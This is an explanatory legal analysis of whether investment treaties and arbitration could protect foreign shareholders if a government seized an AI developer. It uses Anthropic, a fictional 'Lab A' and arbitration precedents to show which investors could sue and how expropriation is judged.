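# Investment treaties, arbitration and international notification as checks on government seizure of AI developers

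## How a government might seize an AI developer, and which outside rules could apply

An investment treaty is an agreement in which states promise to protect the property of each other's investors. If a state breaks the promise, an investor from the other state can often sue it for compensation before a panel of arbitrators. Foreign owners have mostly used these treaties over assets such as oil fields, mines and power stations. In principle they could also use them over companies that build advanced AI systems, since the leading ones have foreign shareholders and governments increasingly treat them as a matter of national security.

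The worry is a pretextual seizure, a takeover in which the government's stated reason is not its real one. A government might cite national security or a dangerous new capability when it wants to punish a company's leaders or control the technology itself. Such a claim would be easy to make because AI companies have spent years warning the public that their products could be dangerous, and officials can keep the supposed evidence secret.

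Domestic institutions are normally the main check on a government that tries to seize an AI developer. Courts can strike down an unlawful order, the legislature can investigate or refuse funding, and agencies can refuse to carry out the order. But a government strong enough to take a major company for political reasons may also have appointed many of the judges, hold a majority in the legislature and be able to dismiss the heads of the agencies. The main reason to look abroad is that foreign governments and international arbitrators do not depend on that government for their jobs or budgets. However, investment law protects only foreign owners, and usually only by awarding them money.

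### Four forms of seizure

The simplest form of seizure is a buyout of every shareholder. Keith Porcaro's *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (2026) starts with a hypothetical company that has 100 million shares at $2 each. The government takes all the shares and pays $200 million. Shareholders might go to court to ask for a premium above the market price, but if the seizure has proper legal authority, they will probably get about $200 million. The government could instead take 51% of the shares for $102 million and still be able to hire and fire the directors. The remaining shareholders might then argue that it had effectively taken their property too. They would have a better case if the government shut the company down than if it kept the business running much as before.

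Unlike in the toy company, shareholders' voting power in many technology companies doesn't match their financial stake. This allows a second form of seizure, the control-share seizure, in which the government takes only the shares that carry voting or appointment rights and leaves the other shareholders in place. Porcaro notes that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but controls 61% of the votes. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI holds 26% of its stock but appoints the whole board.

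Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has gone further, with five classes of share set out in its S-1, the disclosure document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each and a claim on the company's value. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove most of the board. Neither special share has economic rights, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

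The US government may take almost any kind of property, including corporate stock, if it pays just compensation. Whoever holds the Class F and Class T shares effectively runs Anthropic, but neither share has a claim on the company's profits or assets. Porcaro therefore argues that the compensation due for the pair might be far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic then hoped to go public. It would probably not be zero, since control is worth something. The Class A holders would keep their shares, and Porcaro thinks their own claim to compensation could be surprisingly weak. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its stated purpose ahead of shareholders' returns, and Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that the trust may act against their financial interests.

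*Boston Chamber of Commerce v. Boston* (1910) helps the government on price, because the Supreme Court measured compensation by what the owner had lost, not by what the taker had gained. The founders could still answer that they had lost the power to direct a company worth over a trillion dollars, and that buyers routinely pay for control. The point about the Class A holders seems weaker. They accepted the risk that founders and trustees would sometimes put safety before profit, but not necessarily the same risk from a government that took the founders' place.

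The share structure also complicates a seizure. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, a government that took only the Class T share could find its choices reversed. One that also took the founders' shares would still have to deal with employees, who hold another class of shares with votes on certain special matters. Porcaro calls the approach fairly novel, expects that a court might be sceptical of it, and adds that shareholders would sue and engineers could leave. He also thinks a seizure may be unlikely any time soon. The vulnerability remained after Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation that Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, puts at roughly $1.5 trillion.

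In a third form of seizure, the government takes control of the company's decisions but not its shares. Under an emergency order, officials might run the company themselves, install an administrator or require their consent to major decisions, as the Dutch government did in 2025 with the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia. The classic American case is from 1952, when President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills during a labour dispute, while the owners kept their title. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held that Truman had no authority to do this without Congress. Shareholders of an AI developer would surely raise the same objection to a seizure by presidential order alone.

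The fourth form is an order about the model itself. A government can forbid a developer from offering a model to some or all of its customers, or compel it to supply the model for a use it has refused. The owners and managers stay in place. But an AI developer's value depends on what it can sell, and a lasting order can remove much of that value or give the government most of what it wanted from a takeover.

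### What has happened in the United States

As of November 2026 the US government has not seized an AI developer, but it has used strong measures against one, Anthropic. The dispute began over a contract in which Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) recounts. In the notice to Congress, which Bloomberg Government obtained (*Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026), Hegseth called the designation "necessary to protect our national security".

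On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from any foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by switching both off for all customers. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The eighteen-day shutdown was close to the fourth form of seizure, although the order itself covered only foreign nationals.

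These events partly support the case for looking abroad and partly weaken it. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calls the designation "a legally dubious power play" and describes Congress as largely absent. But a federal judge blocked one of the two designations in March and struck it down in August, though an appeals court upheld the other in September. The measures also did not visibly cripple the company, whose annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in mid-February to over $47 billion in May, according to the Congressional Research Service. The argument for outside law therefore has to rest on a worse situation than the one in 2026, in which judges no longer rule against the government, or do so too late to matter.

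Proposals for government ownership have been milder than seizure. According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had spent a year promoting the idea of a public stake to the administration when, in June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on top AI companies, payable in stock. People in the industry had 1–5% in mind. Semafor reported that the treasury and commerce secretaries disagreed about where the shares should be held and that the administration had made no decision. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Altman proposed a stake of 5% in each leading developer, which would have needed approval from Congress. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump said that he would not nationalise the AI labs. Asked about taking shares in them, as the government had in the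 chipmaker Intel, he answered "I might", according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in that company.

A stake that a company offers freely is not a seizure, but it is hard to tell when an offer is free. Semafor's reporter thought the June export controls could be a step towards public equity, though this was her opinion, not a report of any plan.

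Outright nationalisation of AI developers remains a matter of speculation and advocacy. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who heads the software company Palantir, claimed in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs. Futurism quotes Altman as saying in March that he had thought about nationalisation and that it did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory". On 30 October the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) openly called for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies and expects state control to grow through equity stakes, export controls and security vetoes instead. Judging by events so far, that looks like the better forecast.

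In November, the US government got its way at Nvidia without an order or any other formal act that a shareholder could easily challenge. Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive days after its board had turned down his offer to return. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Nvidia is a chipmaker, not a developer of the kind discussed here, and its investors had little reason to complain because its share price rose by more than 31%.

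### The baseline at home

An outside rule is useful only if it adds to the protection owners already have under American law. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. Foreign owners can rely on it too. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that a Russian company could claim just compensation, as a citizen could, for shipbuilding contracts the government had requisitioned during the First World War.

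A Japanese or Singaporean shareholder whose shares the government took outright would therefore have a claim in American courts even without a treaty. A treaty might add a forum that the seizing government does not staff, and standards of conduct that go beyond payment for what was taken. Those standards matter most in a control-share seizure, where the foreign investor keeps all its shares and must show that it has lost something else the law protects.

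### The rules from outside

States have concluded more than 2,500 investment treaties (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026, *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*). Some are bilateral investment treaties (BITs), and others are chapters of free trade agreements (FTAs). Most forbid the host state, where the investment is made, from expropriating it without compensation. Expropriation is direct when the state takes title or possession, and indirect when the owner keeps title but loses most of the investment's value, use or control. Most treaties also promise fair and equitable treatment, which rules out arbitrary, bad-faith or seriously unfair conduct. An investor can usually prove a breach of this standard more easily than expropriation. An older type, the treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation (FCN treaty), also protects property, but it is usually for the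 home state, whose nationality the investor holds, to enforce it, often at the International Court of Justice (ICJ).

Investor-state arbitration lets a foreign investor sue the host state directly. The two sides appoint the arbitrators, who sit outside the host state's courts, and two widely ratified conventions make the resulting awards enforceable in many countries. An investor can use arbitration only if its home state has a suitable treaty with the host state. Lightfoot and colleagues found relatively few claims by technology companies so far, with mixed results in those that have ended. They predict more claims, though two of the three work for Cooley, the law firm that published the study jointly with a research institute.

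Governments have the most latitude under investment law when they cite security as the reason for seizing an AI developer. Many treaties contain a security exception, a clause that lets a state act to protect its essential security interests despite its other treaty promises. A self-judging exception covers whatever the state itself "considers necessary", although arbitrators may still ask whether the state invoked it in good faith. Under a non-reviewable exception, they must accept the state's word once it invokes the clause. If a treaty has no security exception, the state can still plead necessity, a defence in general international law for states facing grave and imminent peril.

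A notification duty requires a government to tell other states or an international body that it has taken a certain measure, and why. For example, a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights that suspends civil liberties in an emergency must notify the other parties. The duty doesn't stop the measure or compensate anyone, but it commits the government early to a written reason, which its allies may know enough to doubt.

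### Lab A, an invented example

Whether any of this would work depends on who the shareholders are. Lab A, a fictional US developer worth $1 trillion, has the following owners.

| Holder | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese group | 10% | $100 billion |
| Singapore state fund | 2% | $20 billion |
| Gulf state fund | 2% | $20 billion |
| Korean chipmaker | 1% | $10 billion |
| US holders | 85% | $850 billion |

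This mix of investors is realistic enough. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority both joined Anthropic's September 2025 funding round, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*.

After a political quarrel with Lab A's leaders, the US government takes the company's control shares. It announces that Lab A's newest model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stricter controls are supposed to apply. Buying the whole company would have cost about $1 trillion, and buying 51% about $510 billion. If Porcaro is right, the control shares cost far less. The government has taken none of the $150 billion of ordinary shares that the four foreign investors hold. But those investors have lost the management they invested in, and they will also lose money if the share price falls. A 10% fall would cost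 the Japanese group $10 billion and the Korean chipmaker $1 billion.

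## Which investors could bring a claim, and under which treaty

A foreign shareholder in a seized AI developer can go to arbitration only if its home state has an investment treaty in force with the host state, the treaty covers the kind of holding it has, and the treaty lets investors sue. Most shareholders in the leading American developers fail at least one of these conditions.

### Owners with no treaty claim

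The US–Singapore Free Trade Agreement is a good guide to the rules, since other recent American treaties use much the same wording. Its investment chapter, Chapter 15, protects investors of one country who invest in the other, so an American who owns shares in an American company has no claim under it. A second passport may not help, because the chapter treats dual nationals as having only their "dominant and effective" nationality. A Singaporean-American engineer who has spent twenty years in California would probably count as American.

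At Anthropic this excludes the people and companies with the most to lose. The seven co-founders together own about 10%, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). After the flotation, Amazon holds 14.7% and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. These holders, like the company's American employees and venture capital funds, would have to rely on American courts.

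Anthropic could not bring a treaty claim for itself, because it is a Delaware corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Chapter 15* allows a foreign investor to claim on behalf of a local company only if the investor owns or controls it, and no foreign shareholder is close to controlling Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Foreign shareholders and their treaties

It is hard to say exactly how much of these companies foreigners own. According to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic's prospectus discloses only Amazon and Alphabet as significant shareholders and does not name investors who hold less than 5% and are not selling. Most public information about the others comes from funding announcements, which tend to list the participants but not their stakes.

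Anthropic (2026) named several foreign investors when it raised $65 billion in May. Singapore's state investment companies, GIC and Temasek, both invested, and GIC co-led the round. Other foreign investors included the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, the Scottish asset manager Baillie Gifford, Canada's Brookfield, the Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix, and NTTVC, a venture fund tied to the Japanese telecoms group NTT. Darasha reports that the Qatar Investment Authority also joined the round, its third.

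GIC has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic, by a Bloomberg estimate that Asianet Newsable cites, and led the company's $30 billion round in February, according to GIC (2026). SK Telecom, a Korean phone company that first invested in 2023, had a stake worth about $3.75 billion at the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, according to Lee (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO*. In *SKT 앤스로픽 지분가치 3.6조~4조, '6조' 기대엔 못 미쳐*, 정 calculates that this stake is roughly 0.3% of the outstanding shares and reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was due to buy $500 million of Anthropic stock alongside the flotation. The Japanese group SoftBank has a much larger position in OpenAI, having invested $64.6 billion by 1 October 2026 for a stake of about 13%, according to TNOnline's *SoftBank investe mais US$ 10 bilhões na OpenAI*.

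| Investor | Home state | Developer and stake | Treaty with the United States | Arbitration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic, over $4.5 billion invested; percentage not disclosed | FTA, in force since 2004 | Yes |
| Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic, not disclosed | FTA, in force since 2004 | Yes |
| SK Telecom | South Korea | Anthropic, about 0.3% | FTA, in force since 2012 | Yes |
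| Samsung, SK hynix | South Korea | Anthropic, not disclosed | FTA, in force since 2012 | Yes |
| Jaan Tallinn | Estonia | Anthropic, not disclosed | BIT, in force since 1997 | Probably |
| SoftBank | Japan | OpenAI, about 13% | FCN treaty of 1953 | No |
| NTTVC | Japan | Anthropic, not disclosed | FCN treaty of 1953 | No |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic, not disclosed | No investment treaty | No |
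| MGX | United Arab Emirates | Anthropic, not disclosed | No investment treaty | No |
| Brookfield | Canada | Anthropic, not disclosed | USMCA, in force since 2020 | No |
| Baillie Gifford | United Kingdom | Anthropic, not disclosed | No investment treaty | No |
| TSMC | Taiwan | Anthropic, $500 million purchase | None with arbitration | No |

Rich countries mostly signed investment treaties to protect their own companies in poorer countries, and seldom saw a need for them with one another. The United States has about 40 bilateral investment treaties in force, mainly with smaller or less wealthy economies. Coverage therefore has little to do with how close an ally a country is or how much its investors have at stake. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype and an early backer of Anthropic, probably has a better route to arbitration than SoftBank, which would depend on the Japanese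 government to enforce Japan's treaty with the United States.

Canadian investors could once sue the United States under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), but the USMCA, which replaced it in July 2020, provides no arbitration between Canadian investors and the US government. After President Biden revoked the permit for the Keystone XL pipeline in January 2021, the Canadian pipeline company TC Energy claimed more than $15 billion under transitional rules that allowed some NAFTA claims until 2023. In 2024 a majority of the tribunal dismissed the case because NAFTA's investment protections had ended before Biden revoked the permit. Brookfield, which is also Canadian, would face the same obstacle if the US government seized Anthropic.

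Either side can also terminate the US–Korea agreement on 180 days' notice, and the agreement lacks the clause, common in BITs, that protects existing investments for ten years or more after termination. In principle, a government could therefore terminate the agreement before a seizure. This doesn't seem very likely, since the government would have to wait six months and give up a whole trade agreement to avoid a few claims.

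### State funds

Temasek and GIC qualify as investors under *Chapter 15*, even though the Singaporean state owns both and the claims procedure was designed for private investors. The chapter defines an investor as "a Party or a national or an enterprise of a Party", and it counts an enterprise whether its owners are private or governmental. The government of Singapore would apparently qualify too.

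Whether a state-owned investor can bring a claim may depend on the forum. Many investors use the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body whose founding convention covers disputes between a state and a *national* of another state. Aron Broches, the convention's main architect, thought a state-owned company should count as a national unless it was acting as an agent of its government or performing an essentially governmental function. In *CSOB v. Slovakia* (1999), the tribunal allowed a claim by a bank majority-owned by the Czech state to proceed because the bank's activities were commercial, even though some of them served state policy.

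Temasek would probably pass this test easily. GIC is a slightly harder case because it manages Singapore's foreign reserves, which American lawyers might call a governmental function, but buying shares in a start-up for profit still looks commercial. *Chapter 15* also lets a claimant use the arbitration rules of UNCITRAL, a United Nations commission. Those rules contain no such limit, so GIC could avoid the argument by choosing them.

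### Small stakes

The treaty sets no minimum shareholding for foreign investors. *Chapter 15* lists "shares, stock, and other forms of equity participation" among the assets it covers, along with loans, options and other derivatives. The asset must have the characteristics of an investment, such as a commitment of capital, an expectation of profit or the assumption of risk. Ordinary shares bought for money easily meet this test, and non-voting shares seem to as well. Since Anthropic's listing, anyone in Singapore or Seoul can become a protected investor by buying a share on Nasdaq, but few people would spend millions of dollars on lawyers to recover a loss on a few shares.

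Small shareholders have won such cases. Mason, an American hedge fund, held roughly 2% of a Samsung company in 2015, when South Korean officials interfered in a vote on its merger with another Samsung company. Mason sued under the US–Korea agreement, and in 2024 the tribunal awarded it about $32 million. The award is an encouraging precedent for Korean shareholders of an American developer, who would rely on the same treaty and make a similar complaint that a government interfered with control of the company without taking their shares.

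A serious objection, though, is that the loss may belong to the company rather than its shareholders. If a seizure damages Lab A's business, the company suffers first, and its shareholders lose only because their shares fall in value. *Chapter 15* has one provision for investors claiming for their own loss and another for investors claiming for the company's loss, and the second requires the investor to own or control the company. The US government has long argued, under similar wording in NAFTA, that a minority shareholder cannot use the first provision to recover the company's loss.

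The tribunal in *GAMI v. Mexico* (2004) did not accept that this barred the claim. GAMI was an American company that owned 14% of a Mexican sugar group, and Mexico had expropriated five of the group's mills but none of GAMI's shares. The tribunal heard the case, though GAMI lost on the merits. Tribunals do not have to follow each other's decisions, so the United States could make the argument again. But it could not settle the point alone, because under the Singapore agreement an official interpretation binds the arbitrators only if it comes from a joint committee of the two governments. Singapore would have little reason to agree to an interpretation that defeated its own funds' claims.

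An investor with a 2% stake never controlled the company, so it cannot claim that the government deprived it of control. Its best complaint is probably that the state, for an improper reason, replaced the managers and rules that were in place when it invested.

### Holdings through other companies

Large investors often hold shares through subsidiaries. SK Telecom made its first investment in Anthropic through an American subsidiary, according to SBS News' *앤트로픽 상장으로 최태원 SK그룹 4조 4천억 원 '잭폿'*. As an American company, the subsidiary could not bring a treaty claim against the United States. But the US–Korea agreement, like the Singapore one, covers assets that an investor owns or controls "directly or indirectly", so SK Telecom could bring the claim as the Korean parent. The same reasoning should apply to shares held through a wholly owned subsidiary in the Cayman Islands or another offshore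 centre.

Treaty protection is weaker for investors who hold their stake through a fund that somebody else runs. Lee reports that the Korean internet company Naver invested in Anthropic through an outside fund. A typical investor in such a fund has a right to a share of the profits but does not own the underlying shares or decide when to sell them. Naver might have to depend on the fund's manager to bring a claim, and the manager may come from a country without a treaty. Investors who care about treaty protection would do better to hold their shares directly or through a company they own.

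To start an arbitration under *Chapter 15*, an investor must also waive its right to begin or continue other proceedings about the same measure, except to seek a temporary court order protecting its position during the arbitration. GIC therefore could not seek compensation in an American court and in arbitration at the same time. If American courts were still working properly, some foreign shareholders might sensibly choose them. An investor has three years from when it learned, or should have learned, of the breach and the loss to start an arbitration, so it can try the courts first and switch to arbitration if the judges seem unwilling to rule against the government.

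### Restructuring through a treaty country

An investor whose home country lacks a suitable treaty can try to hold its investment through a company in a country that has one. SoftBank, for example, might transfer its OpenAI shares to a company in Singapore. A developer might go further and place its whole business under a Singaporean holding company, so that even its American founders owned their shares through a foreign company.

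*Tokios Tokelés v. Ukraine* (2004) gives this idea some support. Tokios Tokelés was a publishing company registered in Lithuania but 99% owned by Ukrainians. It claimed that Ukrainian authorities had harassed its subsidiary in Kyiv with tax investigations and document seizures after the subsidiary published a book favourable to the opposition politician Yulia Tymoshenko. Ukraine objected that the case was really one of Ukrainians suing their own government. Two of the three arbitrators rejected the objection. The treaty between Ukraine and Lithuania defined a Lithuanian investor as a company established under Lithuanian law, and they saw no reason to add a condition about ownership. The presiding arbitrator, Prosper Weil, dissented because he thought the investment arbitration system existed to protect *foreign* investment.

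The case resembles what people fear could happen to AI developers, since the complaint was of political retaliation against a company's owners. But it gives only limited support for a last-minute move, because the owners had founded the Lithuanian company in 1989, years before the treaty, so nobody could accuse them of setting it up to obtain a claim. They also lost on the merits in 2007.

A company that restructures too late to gain treaty protection can have its claim refused, as happened in *Philip Morris Asia v. Australia* (2015). In April 2010 the Australian government announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. In February 2011 the tobacco group Philip Morris transferred its Australian business to a subsidiary in Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia, and a few months later the subsidiary gave notice of a claim. The tribunal refused to hear it,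 finding an abuse of rights because there was already a reasonable prospect of this dispute when the group restructured, and because treaty protection was the main, and perhaps only, purpose of the transfer.

Tribunals have generally accepted that a company may choose its structure to gain treaty protection, just as it might for tax reasons, provided it does so before the dispute is foreseeable. In *Mobil v. Venezuela* (2010), the oil company had placed its Venezuelan projects under a Dutch holding company after the government began raising royalties and taxes. The tribunal accepted the structure for later disputes, including the one over nationalisation, but not for disputes that had already begun.

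An American developer that restructured in late 2026 would therefore probably be too late to bring a treaty claim over the measures taken against Anthropic between February and June. A later seizure is harder to judge. The government would point to months of public talk about nationalisation and state stakes. The developer would answer that Trump had ruled nationalisation out, and that general talk is very different from Australia's announcement of a specific law. The developer's argument seems stronger for now, but that would change quickly if the government announced a plan, or even if documents later revealed a serious private threat.

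Denial-of-benefits clauses are a bigger obstacle than timing. American treaties usually contain one, but the Lithuanian treaty did not. *Chapter 15* lets the United States refuse protection to a Singaporean company if investors from the United States or a third country own or control it and it has no substantial business activities in Singapore. The United States could therefore refuse protection to a Singaporean mailbox company owned by SoftBank or by an AI developer's American founders. This part of the clause does not apply to GIC and Temasek, because Singapore owns them.

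In *Pac Rim v. El Salvador* (2012), the tribunal applied a similar clause in another American trade agreement. A Canadian mining group had moved the subsidiary that held its Salvadoran investments from the Cayman Islands to Nevada in 2007, which made the subsidiary American and seemingly covered by the agreement. The tribunal found no abuse of process, since the dispute was not yet highly probable when the subsidiary moved, but it dismissed the treaty claims because the Nevada company did no real business in the United States. It let El Salvador invoke the clause even though the claim was already under way. An investor could therefore believe for years that it was protected and learn otherwise only after suing.

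A developer that wanted a dependable treaty claim would need real operations in its new home state, including staff, offices and decision-making. It would also have few countries to choose from. The Netherlands, Luxembourg, Ireland and Switzerland are popular homes for holding companies, but none has a treaty that would let a company based there take the United States to arbitration. Singapore is perhaps the most natural candidate.

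Even a real move might not protect voting control, which the government would most want. If Anthropic's founders had put the Class F share that gives them this control into a Singaporean company, the United States could argue that the share lacks the characteristics of an investment because it carries no claim on profits and has little or no capital behind it. The founders could answer, as they would in a dispute over compensation, that buyers pay for control. No well-known case seems to settle the question for a share of this kind.

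The move could also make a seizure more likely. A government that already distrusted a developer would be unlikely to welcome its ownership moving abroad, and could present the transfer itself as a security threat. The models, computers and most of the staff would still be in the United States, where the government could seize them. Restructuring looks more useful for a foreign shareholder with an existing business in Singapore or South Korea than for an American developer.

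### Developers in Britain, France and China

Other countries' treaties leave gaps too. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner, Alphabet, is American. Britain and the United States have no investment treaty, so if a British government seized DeepMind, Alphabet would suffer by far the largest loss but have no treaty claim as an American investor. It might have one if it already held DeepMind through a company in a country that has a treaty with Britain. Many older British treaties define a company's nationality by its place of incorporation and contain no denial-of-benefits clause, so the reasoning in *Tokios Tokelés* would help Alphabet more under those treaties than it would help any investor with a claim against the United States.

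Mistral, the leading French developer, has a different mix of owners. ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, bought about 11% of it in September 2025. France and the Netherlands have no investment treaty with each other, and one would be of little use because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Achmea* (2018) that arbitration clauses in treaties between member states are incompatible with EU law. ASML would have to go to the French courts and rely on EU rules on the free movement of capital. That may well be an adequate substitute for arbitration as long as those courts remain independent. Mistral's American venture investors are covered only by a 1959 treaty similar to the Japanese FCN treaty. A shareholder from Abu Dhabi might do better because France has an investment treaty with the United Arab Emirates, so the same fund could have a claim over a French developer but not over an American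 one.

China is a harder test because its courts offer less protection against the government. Zhipu, one of its best-known AI developers, raised money in 2024 from Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. China and Saudi Arabia have had an investment treaty since the 1990s, but Chinese treaties of that period generally allow arbitration only over the *amount* of compensation for an expropriation. If China took control of Zhipu but not ownership, it might deny that it had expropriated anything. Prosperity7 would then first have to persuade the arbitrators that they could decide whether an expropriation had occurred, and tribunals have disagreed about this under similar treaties. American shareholders would have no claim because the United States and China have never had an investment treaty.

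### Lab A's shareholders

Foreign investors own 15% of Lab A, worth $150 billion, but only those holding $30 billion of that, or 3% of the company, can take a claim to a tribunal. They are the Singaporean fund, with $20 billion, and the Korean chipmaker, with $10 billion. The Japanese group owns two-thirds of the foreign stake, but it is covered only by the FCN treaty, which does not let it start an arbitration. The Gulf fund has no treaty.

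This figure depends a good deal on how the investors arranged their holdings. If the Korean chipmaker had bought its shares through a fund it did not control, the total might fall to 2%. If the Japanese group had moved its stake several years earlier to a subsidiary with a real business in Singapore, the total could rise to 13%, or $130 billion. A single investor's choice of holding company could change the total by more than all the other treaty claims combined.

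The potential claims are also much smaller than the holdings. Suppose the government takes the control shares and the price of the ordinary shares falls by 10%. Lab A's owners would lose $100 billion in total, including $3 billion lost by the Singaporean fund and the Korean chipmaker between them. That $3 billion is roughly the most the two could claim for the fall in price, before interest.

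## When a takeover counts as expropriation

Lab A's Singaporean and Korean shareholders can challenge the seizure before a tribunal. To win, they must show that the US government broke a promise in their treaty, and a fall in the value of their shares is not enough to show this. The promise about expropriation may not be the best basis for a claim by investors who keep their shares, though it is the obvious one to try.

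### The four conditions

Investment treaties allow expropriation under certain conditions. The investment chapter of the US–Korea agreement, *Chapter Eleven Investment*, requires that the taking serve a public purpose, not discriminate, follow due process of law, and come with "prompt, adequate, and effective compensation". The US–Singapore agreement sets the same four conditions.

Compensation is the fair market value immediately before the taking, ignoring any price change caused by news of the government's plans. If rumours of a seizure had cut Lab A's value from $1 trillion to $800 billion, the government would still have to base compensation on $1 trillion.

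In practice, a government that breaks these conditions can keep what it seized if it pays. A seizure with no genuine public purpose breaches the treaty even if the government pays in full, but the tribunal can order only money, or the return of the property with an option to pay instead. The ban on discrimination would probably not be much of an obstacle to the US government seizing Lab A, because Americans own 85% of the company and the government could say that it had treated them no better than the foreign owners.

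An investor who promptly receives the market price for its shares has little to claim. Disputes are harder when the government says that it has not taken anything from the investor and so owes no compensation.

### The tests for indirect expropriation

An annex to the Korean agreement describes indirect expropriation as government action with "an effect equivalent to direct expropriation without formal transfer of title or outright seizure". The investor must first identify a property right that the state has interfered with, then show what tribunals usually call substantial deprivation, which is a high bar. *The Evolution of Indirect Expropriation Clauses* (2016), a study of Singapore's treaties, quotes the tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006) as noting that many other tribunals had refused compensation where a measure had not destroyed all or almost all of an investment's value.

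The annex tells tribunals to weigh three factors in particular:

- The economic impact of the measure, although a loss of value "standing alone" does not establish an expropriation.
- How far the measure interferes with "distinct, reasonable investment-backed expectations". An investor in a heavily regulated industry has less reason to expect that the rules will stay the same.
- The character of the measure, including its objectives and context. A tribunal may ask whether the state imposed a "special sacrifice" on one investor beyond what it should have to bear for the public interest.

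For the Singapore agreement, the two governments set out the same three factors in letters they exchanged in May 2003. The factors come from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), the US Supreme Court's leading case on when regulation becomes a taking. A treaty therefore gives a foreign investor who claims indirect expropriation a different forum but not a much easier test.

### When the state displaces the managers

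A state can expropriate a business without taking its shares, by forcing out the people who run it. In the best-known cases, investors won when officials had physically stopped them from running the business, and lost when officials had only made it less profitable.

Pope & Talbot, an American timber company, owned three sawmills in British Columbia. To carry out an agreement with the United States, Canada began charging a fee on lumber exports above a quota. The company claimed that this had expropriated its Canadian business. In 2000 the tribunal held that interference is expropriation only if it substantially restricts the owner's ability to "use, enjoy or dispose of its property", in the words of Canada's official summary of the award, *Dispute Settlement*. The tribunal noted that Canada had not supervised the staff, taken the sales proceeds, blocked dividends or interfered in the choice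 of directors. The company still fully controlled its mills, so this claim failed.

In *Biloune v. Ghana* (1989), by contrast, the tribunal found that the combined effect of the government's actions was expropriation. Mr Biloune, a Syrian businessman, was building a resort complex in Accra through a local company that he largely owned and ran. The authorities ordered the work to stop, demolished part of the site, detained him for thirteen days and deported him. The project could not continue without him. The tribunal did not think it had to establish why the officials had acted.

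In *Biwater Gauff v. Tanzania* (2008), a British-German company held 51% of City Water, which had a ten-year contract to run the water system in Dar es Salaam. City Water performed badly. In 2005 the government announced that the contract was over, occupied City Water's offices, installed new management and deported its senior managers, without waiting for the contractual process to finish. The tribunal found an expropriation but awarded no damages, because by then the investment was worth nothing.

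The American company Sempra owned about 43% of two Argentine gas distributors. During the financial crisis of 2002, Argentina converted their dollar tariffs into pesos at a very unfavourable rate and then froze them. Sempra lost a great deal of money, but the distributors' own managers still ran them, and in 2007 an arbitration tribunal rejected the expropriation claim. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?*, an analysis of the Dutch intervention at Nexperia, quotes the tribunal's list of acts that might have counted as expropriation, including "managing the day-to-day operations of the company" and depriving the company of control "in whole or in part". A review committee later annulled the award because of how the tribunal had handled Argentina's security defence. The annulment weakens the award as a precedent, though lawyers still cite the list.

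### The police-powers rule

States routinely close unsafe factories and ban dangerous products without paying the owners, which the police-powers rule allows. In *Saluka v. Czech Republic* (2006), the tribunal held that a state does not expropriate when it adopts general regulations "commonly accepted as within the police power of States". Under the Korean annex's version of the rule, non-discriminatory regulation that a government designs and applies to protect "legitimate public welfare objectives", such as health and safety, is not indirect expropriation except in rare circumstances. These include action that is "extremely severe or disproportionate in light of its purpose or effect".

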